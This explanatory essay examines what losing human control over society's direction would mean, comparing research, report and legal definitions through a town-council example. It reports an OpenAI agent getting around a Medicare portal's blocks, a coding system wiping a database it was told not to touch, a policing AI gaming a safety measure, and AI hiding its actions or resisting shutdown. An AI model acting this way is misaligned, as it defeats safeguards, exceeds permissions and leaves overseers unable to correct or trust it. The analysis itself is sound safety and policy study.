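# Losing human control over society's direction: what it would mean and how it could be recognised

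## What does it mean to lose control over where society is going?

Loss of human control over societal direction is a hypothetical condition in which automated systems, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), determine how a society develops, and the people living in it no longer have a real say. Societal direction includes large choices, such as what a country taxes and builds and which wars it fights, and large trends that nobody voted on, such as the emptying of villages or the spread of the car. People influence these things by voting, but also by working, buying, striking, moving away and arguing.

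The worry that AI could displace this influence predates the systems now in use. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) called it losing control of the future. They wrote that human attempts to shape the world are so far the only goal-directed process influencing the future. That would change if AI systems came to run infrastructure and corporations, and people could lose some or all of their control if they did not understand the systems well enough to know what they were optimising for. In one of their examples, a police force deploys AI to make neighbourhoods safer and later finds that the system has raised only the reported sense of safety, by driving down complaints and hiding failures. They thought a gradual loss might be more plausible than a sudden one, with people failing to notice until society depended on the systems almost entirely.

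The gradual version is usually called gradual disempowerment, a term from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) for the erosion of human influence over economy, state and culture as machines replace human participation. People exert this influence most obviously through voting and consumer choice, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that economies and states have also had to serve people to some extent because they could not run without them. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Kulveit said that states need citizens who pay taxes and fight in armies, and that a state that no longer needs them is less likely to be democratic. This could happen without any machine rebelling. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robot capabilities, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do".

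### Losing control of a system, losing control of a society

Most writing on "loss of control" is about something narrower than losing control over where society is going. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that authors usually mean an inability to constrain the AI itself. Those authors often imply that losing control of the AI leads to losing what people care about, but they don't always make clear how.

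Loss of control over societal direction concerns a whole society and its institutions. It differs from loss of control over an AI system, which means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop a particular system, and either can happen without the other.

In 2026, Australia saw a company lose control of an AI system without society losing control over its direction. In June, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, was researching public medical spending when it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the portal blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and for a time the company did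 not notice them. The direct harm was small because the portal held aggregate figures and no patient histories.

The political response was fairly ordinary. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it also announced a safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. It plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. People found out, objected and began to change the rules, roughly as they would in a society that controls its own direction.

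However, the government's own systems missed the breach. OpenAI told the government about it on 10 September, and says it had learned of it only in August. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledge that such notification was voluntary. The public response therefore depended on a private company's decision to report the breach.

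*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reverse case with a thought experiment. Suppose a government agency invites public comment and verifies identities so well that hardly anyone can pose as many people. Then nearly everyone starts using AI to write their comments. Officials had treated fluent prose, orderly argument and the volume of comments as rough signs of how much people knew and how strongly they felt. Those signs are no longer reliable, because someone who has studied the matter for years and someone who gave it ten seconds now send in equally polished pages. The agency can therefore misread what the public is telling it, even though each comment is admissible and each AI system has behaved as its makers wanted.

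Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe what is at risk as collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. They picture government as a loop in which people send demands to institutions, institutions turn those demands into decisions, and the decisions go back to the public in a form that people can understand and contest. The comment example breaks this loop at only one point in one agency, which is much less than a society losing its direction. But it shows that an inspector could examine every AI system involved, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still not know whether the public's demands were reaching the agency.

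Humans can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can cause this, and one of their examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges lose some of their ability to establish what happened, but no AI system acquires that ability.

### Influence, power, control and steering

These four words overlap in ordinary speech, and the argument depends on keeping them distinct.

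Influence is any difference a person makes to what happens, and control is influence that has a direction. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham, 2015) retells an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who waves their arms in the middle of an intersection causes chaos and so influences the traffic, while a police officer who does the same imposes a pattern on the traffic and so controls it. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) applies this idea to politics, where people control a state when they have an effective influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable.

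Chin and colleagues define control in terms of goals. Someone is in control if they can set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can then reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will come whatever anyone does, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw, because they could not reliably win. Having resources is not enough either, since, as they point out, a farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry. The definition also makes choosing goals part of control, so a society that got everything it asked for but could no longer decide what to ask for would not be in control.

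Power is more general than control. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's rough definition of power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Money is the standard example. A town with a full treasury but no clear goals has plenty of power and not much control.

Steering is the deliberate attempt to direct a society or some part of it. The sociologist Renate Mayntz traces the concept's history in *Steering*, and notes that "govern" comes from a Latin verb for piloting a ship. A government that launches a housing programme has steered even if no houses are built, but it has not controlled the outcome. Postwar theorists, particularly in West Germany, assumed that the state steered society. When ambitious reforms kept missing their targets, others began to doubt that society could be steered at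 all. Mayntz thinks steering is still possible on a small scale, but calls forceful guidance to a defined end an illusion under present-day complexity. Her view is a problem for anyone who fears that machines will take over the steering of society. It is also unclear whether an AI system steers in Mayntz's sense, which requires an intention, or only affects society without intending to.

The central criterion is whether people retain meaningful input into society's direction. Input is meaningful if it makes a real difference to outcomes, in a direction people can recognise as their own. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from nearly the same question in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, asking whether humans will keep the capacity to shape collective outcomes.

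Failure of the criterion can be called societal subversion, though this is not an established term. It means that people no longer have meaningful input into society's direction because automated systems steer it. Institutions may keep their form, so voters might still go to the polls and ministers might still sign laws. This can happen without anyone plotting it, although the word "subversion" may suggest otherwise.

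### A town council

Whole societies are hard to think about, so a smaller example is useful. Suppose a town has an elected council of five that sets the yearly budget by majority vote. Each autumn, the clerk's office gathers the departments' requests and drafts a few possible budgets. Residents bring their complaints to a hearing, and then the council members debate and vote.

One year the town buys an AI system to draft the options. It reads every request and forecast and produces three balanced budgets in an afternoon, all tidier than any the clerk's office managed. The members argue and vote as before. None of the budgets keeps the pool open, because the pool loses money, and nobody thinks to ask for a fourth. The system now has agenda control, the power to decide which options reach the people who choose, and in what order. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview by the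 American research organisation RAND, its policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls this the most subtle way for people to lose control over decisions, since they never learn of the options the AI left out.

Then the members begin to ask the system for advice, because they have day jobs and the budget papers run to a thousand pages. The advice is good, and after a few years a member who votes against it is expected to explain why, so members rarely vote against it.

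Later two members retire and nobody stands for their seats. The town amends its charter and gives both seats to AI systems, with full votes. The three remaining members can still carry any motion they all agree on, but they do not often agree.

By the end, AI systems also run the water supply, the buses and the home-care rota, and they buy what the town needs from suppliers whose own AI systems set the prices. The council can legally order any change, but its members cannot tell what a change would do. The engineers who could have told them have left for other jobs, so the members approve whatever is put before them. Taxes are down a little and the buses are on time. Residents still elect the human members every four years.

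At which step did the town stop steering itself?

It is hard to say when people lost control of the town. Machines got votes when they were given council seats, and that change has a clear legal date, but human members still held a majority afterwards and had already been voting as the system advised for years. The advice may have been the turning point, though councils have always relied on advisers, and a member who follows good advice has not obviously given anything up. The turning point may have come earlier, when the system took over the drafting, since nobody can vote for a budget that nobody has drafted. But the clerk's office used to leave things out too, and few residents would have said that the clerk was running the town. Another possibility is the point when the system took over the running of services, which changed no one's vote but left members with nothing they could sensibly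 do except agree.

There may also have been no such step. Boudreaux warns in the RAND interview that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when control is lost, because each decision to delegate can make perfect sense while thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything. A more sceptical resident might say the town never steered itself, because national grants and the price of pipe always determined its budget. Another might say it steered itself throughout, since its elected council approved each of these changes.

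### Where the criterion is unclear

These answers differ partly because the criterion has five unclear parts, and each resident has quietly settled them in a different way.

One question is who "people" are. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to someone and to some level, so one group can have it in the same situation in which another has lost it. The council members may have lost it while the residents are content. If the directors of the company that supplies the AI systems can change the budget with a phone call, then some people are firmly in control of the town, but they are the directors rather than the residents.

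Deciding what counts as meaningful is no easier. The council's votes legally settled the budget at every stage, so someone who checked only for a valid vote would find nothing wrong. Pettit's standard is much stricter because it requires a direction that people actually accept. Ingham doubts that any single direction could satisfy everyone in a society divided by class and belief. A workable threshold has to require more than formal approval but less than unanimous agreement.

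Another question is who or what steers. In the town, it could be the AI systems or the company behind them. It could also be nobody, if the budget simply results from bargaining between the town's systems and the suppliers' systems.

A loss also has to be measured against a baseline. The year before the town bought the drafting system is a natural choice, but it may overstate how much control people had then. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that channels for public participation have long favoured organised and well-resourced groups. Chin and colleagues cite a stronger view, that people never had control and so cannot lose it.

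Finally, it is unclear how long the condition has to last. A council that lets an AI system run the buses for one winter has hardly lost control of its town. The test is whether people could in practice take back the decisions they have handed over. Boudreaux, speaking to RAND, gives three reasons they might not be able to: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every institution would be costly and complicated. If the town's contract lets the council cancel on ninety days' notice, the arrangement is temporary on paper, but how temporary it is in practice depends on whether anyone could learn to run the waterworks in that time.

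## How have researchers and governments defined the loss?

Existing definitions answer these five questions quite differently, partly because they were written for different purposes. Philosophers wanted to know what it would mean for humanity to lose power, while legislators needed to establish what a company has to report. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to spot loss of control from public information, reports an AI policy practitioner's view that the term remains "poorly defined to date".

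### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The philosopher Adam Bales starts from a scenario in which AI systems actively seize power, and asks in what sense people would have lost power. He sets aside the case in which AI spreads so widely that the world becomes too complicated for people to understand and shape, though he also counts that as disempowerment. His answer depends on a distinction between power over others and the power to do things.

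Someone has power over another person if they can get that person to do things they would not otherwise have done. This need not be bad for the other person. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its good. Power over someone becomes *domination* when it is illegitimate. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes it illegitimate, and the views he discusses can lead to different conclusions about the same case. For example, an AI system might grow rich and hire people at good wages for its own purposes. The system would dominate its staff if legitimate power has to aim at benefiting those under it, but not if it is enough that they actually benefit.

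Some philosophers also think that an agent who could impose its will on others dominates them even if it never does so. By that standard, AI systems that ran the army and the economy and could safely ignore people's interests would probably dominate people from the start. Bales focuses on power that AI systems actually use, because the case of unused power is fairly clear.

Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and Bales focuses mainly on the capacity to build a good life. People who can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or do anything they find meaningful have suffered *incapacitation*.

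*Disenfranchisement* means that humanity as a whole lacks influence over the shape of civilisation, and that AI systems play the key role in deciding how society develops. It comes in degrees and can occur without incapacitation. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The people on Earth might live well and govern themselves, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation did. Bales classes this as disenfranchisement, though he leaves it somewhat open whether it counts as disempowerment.

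Bales's definition of disenfranchisement excludes any process in which humans play a central role, explicitly including the whims of one person. If a general ruled the whole world through obedient AI systems and consulted nobody, billions of people would have no meaningful input into societal direction, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be deciding. The concept therefore cannot replace the criterion of meaningful input, which concerns the people who live in a society rather than whether a human is in charge. Bales also doesn't assume that disempowerment is always bad. He notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic control.

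### Why a gain for AI need not be a loss for people

Bales shows that even if power always comes at someone's expense, this alone does not mean that people must lose power if AI systems gain a lot of it.

Domination comes at someone's expense because it requires someone to dominate, but people can gain power-to, the ability to do things, without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich can do more than before, and so can the patients. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power concerns power-to. Money, energy and computers help with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals would tend to acquire them. The argument therefore uses "power" to mean domination when it claims that one side's gain is another's loss, and power-to when it claims that AI systems will gain power, so its conclusion wouldn't follow even if both claims were true.

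Anyone who wants to repair the argument has to show either that AI systems would come to dominate people or that the systems' growing power-to would in practice cause people to lose something. Bales examines both possibilities.

AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off. Controlling people for these reasons requires capabilities in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak cannot control people, and one that is strong enough may have little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger. Bales also thinks the argument is strongest if AI systems would gain more from force than from trade, which is often untrue between countries. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps with help from other AI systems that people still controlled.

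The other way to defend the argument is that AI systems can affect people without giving them orders. Land, energy and raw materials can be scarce, and what an AI system takes may no longer be available to people. An agent that reshapes the world also changes the conditions in which everyone else lives, even if it has no interest in those people.

Bales thinks AI systems would most plausibly need *broadly-scoped goals*, which apply over long periods and on a large scale, for either route to end in large-scale disenfranchisement. He compares two stock-trading systems. One has the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The other has to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The first can always use more resources, so it has some reason to care what the rest of civilisation does with them. The second would gain nothing from running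 civilisation, and would hardly need to take over the world to stop people from interfering with its advice during that minute. Bales considers whether AI systems will develop broad goals an open empirical question, and he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably.

All of this concerns what would give AI systems a reason to take control, so it does not settle what happens when people hand control over. In the town council example, no system had a goal much broader than balancing a budget or running the buses on time. Bales allows for this in his footnotes, where he says many narrow systems could together disenfranchise humanity without any of them having that goal. He sets the possibility aside because working out how so many systems would interact would take another paper, but for a society that loses its direction gradually, it matters more than his main argument.

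### A smaller share, or too little to live on

Kulveit and colleagues, who consider a gradual loss of control, call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They describe a milder and a more extreme version of this for the economy.

In *relative disempowerment*, people keep considerable wealth but lose their share of economic influence. In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so human work and human wants drive most of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues imagine labour's share falling towards zero while people live comfortably on investments or a basic income. GDP figures would look excellent throughout, but AI systems would make more and more of the economic decisions, and almost all activity might eventually serve purposes that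 have nothing to do with people.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. For example, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy.

The absolute version is close to what Bales calls incapacitation. The relative version resembles his Milky Way scenario, moved to Earth. One weakness of the relative measure is that a share can fall without anyone losing control of what they had before. If AI systems began to mine asteroids and left everything on Earth alone, the human share of the economy would shrink, but people would decide as much about their own society as before. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim, which needs separate evidence, that humanity would lose the ability to direct economic resources towards its chosen ends.

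### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Reports

Official definitions mostly concern loss of control over an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for policymakers by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. In a loss-of-control scenario, at least one general-purpose system would "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The word "anyone's" means that, as with Bales's dictator, control is not lost as long as one person has it, even if everyone else has no say.

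The 2025 report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. They might do so because of a fault in their training or because someone told them to, and the report notes that some AI researchers think humanity ought to cede control to superior machines. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The town council fits the passive form almost exactly, but the report says this form has received particularly little study, and the rest of its chapter covers the active one.

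The passive form also fits poorly with the report's own definition of control. If control is an ability, people who have merely stopped checking may still have it. They have lost it only if the ability has faded with disuse, or if having control means using it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the wording of the definition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The older phrase left unclear whether a loss counts if society could recover from it at ruinous expense, and under the new one it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition and interprets it as covering only catastrophic and existential cases.

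The 2026 report also moved passive loss into a footnote, which refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy for a partial discussion. That chapter is about individuals. One study it cites found that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The chapter mentions that such effects could add up across political and economic systems, but calls this "highly speculative" and says that nobody has good methods for measuring it. Neither this chapter nor the one on machines that resist their operators fully covers passive loss of control by a whole society.

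Other definitions differ on whether they include passive loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both passively ceding control and active undermining. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) left passive loss out of their review of 19 empirical studies, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Their conclusion that loss of control is "weakly plausible" therefore applies to AI systems that seek power, and doesn't address whether a society could drift into dependence.

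### Degrees of loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to make the term "loss of control" more useful by distinguishing degrees of it. They read 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to compare. They placed these 12 on two scales, severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun).

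Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. OpenAI's Medicare breach would probably be one. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is human extinction.

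To place a scenario, they estimated its economic damage in dollars and converted the figure to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where 0 stands for $1 and 100 for $550 trillion. The border between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion, which they adapted from a threshold the US government has used to identify national-level events. On their scale this comes to

100 × log(1.4 × 10⁹) / log(5.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 62.

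They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so every scenario sits on the diagonal of their graph. They acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy and that the boundaries are not exact.

Severity and persistence can combine in four ways, but the summary by Uuk and colleagues names only three: a deviation is low on both, bounded loss is high in severity and low in persistence, and strict loss is high on both. The unnamed combination is a loss that does little visible harm but is permanent. A comfortable society whose members had permanently lost their say would belong here. If the handover made everyone richer, there would be no economic damage to measure. Stix and colleagues deliberately excluded human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, but their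 scale can't be extended to it without a different measure of harm.

### Definitions in European and Californian law

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies that provide these models to comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. It defines loss-of-control risks as those that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The full wording, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking. Every source listed is a characteristic or behaviour of a model, rather than something people have stopped doing.

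This definition does not require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues point out that AI systems already on the market could arguably meet it, and mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. The Safety Report's definition would not cover that case, because control was easy to regain.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which covers frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), sets a much higher threshold. It focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to the AI Safety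 Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these include a loss of control that injures people and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death.

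The table compares these definitions on five points.

| Definition | Who loses | Control over what | To whom | How much | How lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bales: domination | People under illegitimate power | Their own actions | AI systems | A matter of degree | Not specified |
| Bales: incapacitation | People | Their capacity to build a good life | Nobody in particular | A matter of degree | Not specified |
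| Bales: disenfranchisement | Humanity as a species | The shape of civilisation | AI systems | A matter of degree, but one powerful human can block it | Not specified |
| Kulveit and colleagues: relative disempowerment | Humanity | Economic resources and decisions | AI systems | A shrinking share, perhaps with rising wealth | Effectively irreversible if it runs its course |
| Kulveit and colleagues: absolute disempowerment | Humanity | The resources people need to live | AI systems | Too little for basic needs | Effectively irreversible if it runs its course |
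| *International AI Safety Report* | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | The systems themselves | Nobody can oversee, adjust or halt them | No clear path to regaining control |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | The systems themselves | The same, with a focus on active loss | Extremely costly or impossible to reverse |
| Stix and colleagues | The people an event harms | An AI system and the harm it sets off | The system itself | From inconvenience to extinction | From easy to contain to permanent |
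| EU code (European Commission) | "Humans" | A model | Not specified | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut it down | No minimum |
| SB 53 (California Legislature) | The developer or user | A frontier model | The model itself | Enough to risk mass casualties or $1 billion in damage; a lower bar for reporting | No minimum |

None of these definitions specifies other people as the ones who gain control. Most would not count it as a loss if a company or faction used AI to take control of a society from everyone else.

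### Would the law notice a society that delegated everything?

In a hypothetical country, ministries, courts, firms and political parties all leave their decisions to AI systems. The systems follow instructions exactly, never lie, and switch off when told to, but people rarely give them any instructions.

The EU definition would probably not cover this case, because people can still direct, modify and shut down each model. Someone could object, with some force, that people who no longer understand the systems can't direct them "reliably". But the definition deals with one model at a time, and the country's ability to change direction may depend on stopping many. The transport ministry could switch off the model that plans the bus timetables and get by for a while. That doesn't mean people could stop all the systems.

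SB 53 more clearly excludes this case, because an obedient system evades nobody's control and, in this country, need not injure anyone. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would cover little of it either, because nearly everything in its definition of loss of control is a departure from what designers or operators wanted. Stix and colleagues quote the definition, which lists such things as breaking operators' rules, pursuing goals the operators did not intend and subverting shutdown.

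These laws are reasonable as safety rules. They impose duties on developers, who can test whether a model resists shutdown but not whether a parliament still decides anything.

The research definitions handle this case better, though not all of them give a clear answer. Kulveit and colleagues would count the country as disempowered if its people could no longer influence outcomes. The case also looks like passive loss of control as the 2025 Safety Report describes it. Uuk and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes several kinds of control over AI. Under "delegated control", a system acts on its estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for commands. Yampolskiy argues that delegating everything this way amounts to losing control.

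Bales's account is harder to classify. The AI systems would do what people told them, so people may still have influence that they choose not to use. Bales also says in a footnote that if humans died out and left a plan for AI systems to carry out, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. By that reasoning, a standing instruction from living people would presumably also count as directing it.

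### Does the EU's manipulation risk close the gap?

Loss of control is one of four risks that companies following the EU code must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the other three as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do.

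This closes part of the gap, because a model can manipulate people while doing exactly what its operator wants. Suppose a governing party uses a chatbot to mislead millions of voters. The votes are valid and the developer can still shut the model down, so the case falls under the manipulation heading but not the loss-of-control heading. The code is wider here than Bales's concept of disenfranchisement, which does not cover AI systems that shape people's beliefs and preferences, although he thinks they raise similar issues.

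The definition still excludes delegation without deception. Nobody manipulates anyone in the obedient country, and the town council's members followed the system's advice because it was good. The missing swimming pool is less clear, because a system that hid the option to get its way would be manipulating the council. But this system left the pool out because the pool loses money, and the swimmers are no better off than if the council had been manipulated.

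The code also has a more open-ended provision that requires companies to look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A company could in principle list the danger that public bodies will hand too many decisions to its model. But each company assesses only its own models, and the obedient country bought its systems from many suppliers.

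## What must a society be able to do to control its own direction?

Laws and safety reports mostly define loss of control by what an AI system does. Chin and colleagues start from what people can no longer do. They define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are attainable but not inevitable. Much of their framework comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. They intend the framework to cover everything from a thermostat to a country.

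The entity that sets a goal can be separate from the system that achieves it. A person chooses a room's temperature, for example, and the thermostat and heater maintain it. In politics the two overlap. The American government set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and it was also part of the system that achieved it, along with private companies and up to 400,000 workers. This overlap matters when a government brings in AI, because a tool for achieving goals can end up influencing which goals the government sets.

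### Four requirements for control

An entity first has to be able to set goals and change them. Goals form a hierarchy, with ideals such as a fair society at the top and everyday operational goals at the bottom, and the lower ones should serve the higher ones. When a lower goal fails, the entity has to replace it. For example, a tourist who is stuck in traffic can save a holiday by booking a later flight. When a parliament is deadlocked, its members may still meet, but they can't agree on any bill, so the country can't set or change goals through legislation. AI can also make goals harder to change, because an organisation that has paid a great deal for a system built to pursue one goal may keep the goal in order to keep the system.

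The entity also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and checks what the intervention changed. To decide well, it needs a reasonably accurate model of its surroundings. A political party's loop fails if the party sees a large lead in an old poll, stops campaigning in that area, and misses a scandal that has since changed voters' minds. Chin and colleagues mention AI simulations meant to replace opinion polls, which have reportedly made the results less accurate. AI can also take part in deciding. Albania has appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, which hands it some decisions, at least on paper.

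The third requirement is *requisite variety*, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It means having enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbances come along. Suppose a town's emergency office has 3 plans for 12 kinds of emergency, and any given plan leads to a different result in each kind. Each plan can then produce the desired result in at most one kind of emergency, so the office can handle at most 3 of the 12. More generally, the number of different results it has to live with is at least

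disturbances / responses = 12 / 3 = 4.

To get the desired result every time, the office would need 12 plans. Better management of the 3 it has would not be enough.

Speed and timing matter as well as the number of plans. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the air force had *intrinsic variety* (what a system can do) but lacked *effective variety* (what it will actually do). Control depends on effective variety. A democracy's variety includes its ability to correct its own mistakes, so it may have too little variety if elections are very far apart or if nobody can remove a dangerous leader between them.

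This distinction helps with a problem in the *International AI Safety Report*, which defined control as an ability but also counted people as losing it when they merely stopped checking. If control requires effective variety, an ability that people would never use does not give them control. So the hypothetical country whose ministries and courts leave everything to obedient AI systems would have lost control if its people would not step in when something went wrong, even if every off switch worked.

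Finally, the goals of the parts have to be aligned enough with the goals of the whole, though they don't have to be the same. A delivery company needn't care that a driver wants to learn the guitar, but it has a problem if the driver wants to keep the parcels. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefits claimants as high-risk. The system discriminated against certain groups, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. According to Chin and colleagues, the system was presumably picking out features related to nationality and income, which the state had not asked it to find.

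Elections also help keep a government aligned with voters, because a government that works against them risks losing office. But a government can also force people to align with it by restricting what they may say, and AI could make that easier.

Alignment and variety often conflict. A ministry that approves every decision its local offices make will keep them in line, but they may then respond too late to a flood. Chin and colleagues compare good control to the way a shepherd with a dog moves a flock without directing each sheep. By this standard, a town can let AI run its buses without losing control of its direction. Delegating small matters like this may even give the town more control over larger ones.

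### Can humanity or an electorate have goals?

All four requirements assume that somebody has goals. This is much easier to accept for a delivery company than for humanity, which has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Chin and colleagues say that humanity's goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and countless institutions. They describe control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future.

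The response to ozone depletion is an example of a working loop. Scientists detected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals, and the layer gradually began to recover.

They also describe how humanity could fail each requirement. It could give up setting goals if an ideology that wants AI to be humanity's successor gained enough followers. In 2015 there was an attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, around an AI godhead. Their example for the control loop is war, where earlier weapons changed what armies could do, but AI can also influence what armies decide to do. On variety, they cite an estimate that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. Human decision-makers make different mistakes for unrelated reasons, while institutions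 that rely on a few similar models may all make the same mistake at once. Alignment could fail if the algorithms that filter ideas online shift what people collectively want.

It remains doubtful whether humanity has goals. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer them from behaviour. For example, nobody instructed the field of mathematics to discover mathematical truths, but it behaves as if it had that goal. They admit that such attributions may be rather subjective. Humanity often fights wars, so an observer who went only by behaviour might conclude that fighting is one of its goals. Chin and colleagues instead treat war as counterproductive, because they assume that humanity's control loop ideally works towards betterment. They have therefore supplied the goal themselves, and an observer who supplied a different one could reach a different conclusion about whether humanity is in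 control.

A divided electorate poses another problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose a town can afford only one project and its voters form three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pool | Library | Road |
| B | Library | Road | Pool |
| C | Road | Pool | Library |

Two of the three groups prefer the pool to the library, two prefer the library to the road, and two prefer the road to the pool. Every voter has a clear order of preference, but the majority's preferences form a circle, so nobody can say which project the town as a whole wants most.

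The town can still choose one by following a procedure. It might elect a council, which debates the projects and votes for the pool. The pool is then the town's goal in roughly the way a merger is a company's goal even if half the staff oppose it. Chin and colleagues make a similar point when they say that complicated entities set goals through negotiation and communication, for instance in the period before an election.

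If a divided society sets its goals through a procedure, being able to change them later matters at least as much as setting them. When a town chooses to build a pool instead of a road, the people who wanted the road have little reason to regard that as their town's decision unless they can reopen the question later. Many countries have procedures for this, but humanity as a whole has only a few weak ones, such as United Nations development goals and climate treaties. The idea of a society controlling its own direction therefore fits a country with a working parliament much better than it fits humanity.

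### When people lose control and nobody gains it

Chin and colleagues point out that because control means achieving one's own goals, several entities can lose it at the same time. Control can also be lost without anyone else gaining it, as in the example of the courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

Requisite variety explains how this happens. Fake evidence takes much less work to produce than to check, so AI increases the number of disturbances while the court's capacity stays the same. The disturbances need not be hard to handle individually. An office that can easily answer one freedom of information request may miss the legal deadline if a thousand arrive at once.

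Science has had the same trouble with mass-produced papers. One large open-access archive responded by accepting computer science surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed them. This reduces the load by turning some authors away, including honest ones. Courts and public agencies have less freedom to turn people away, because people generally have a right to bring a case or make a request.

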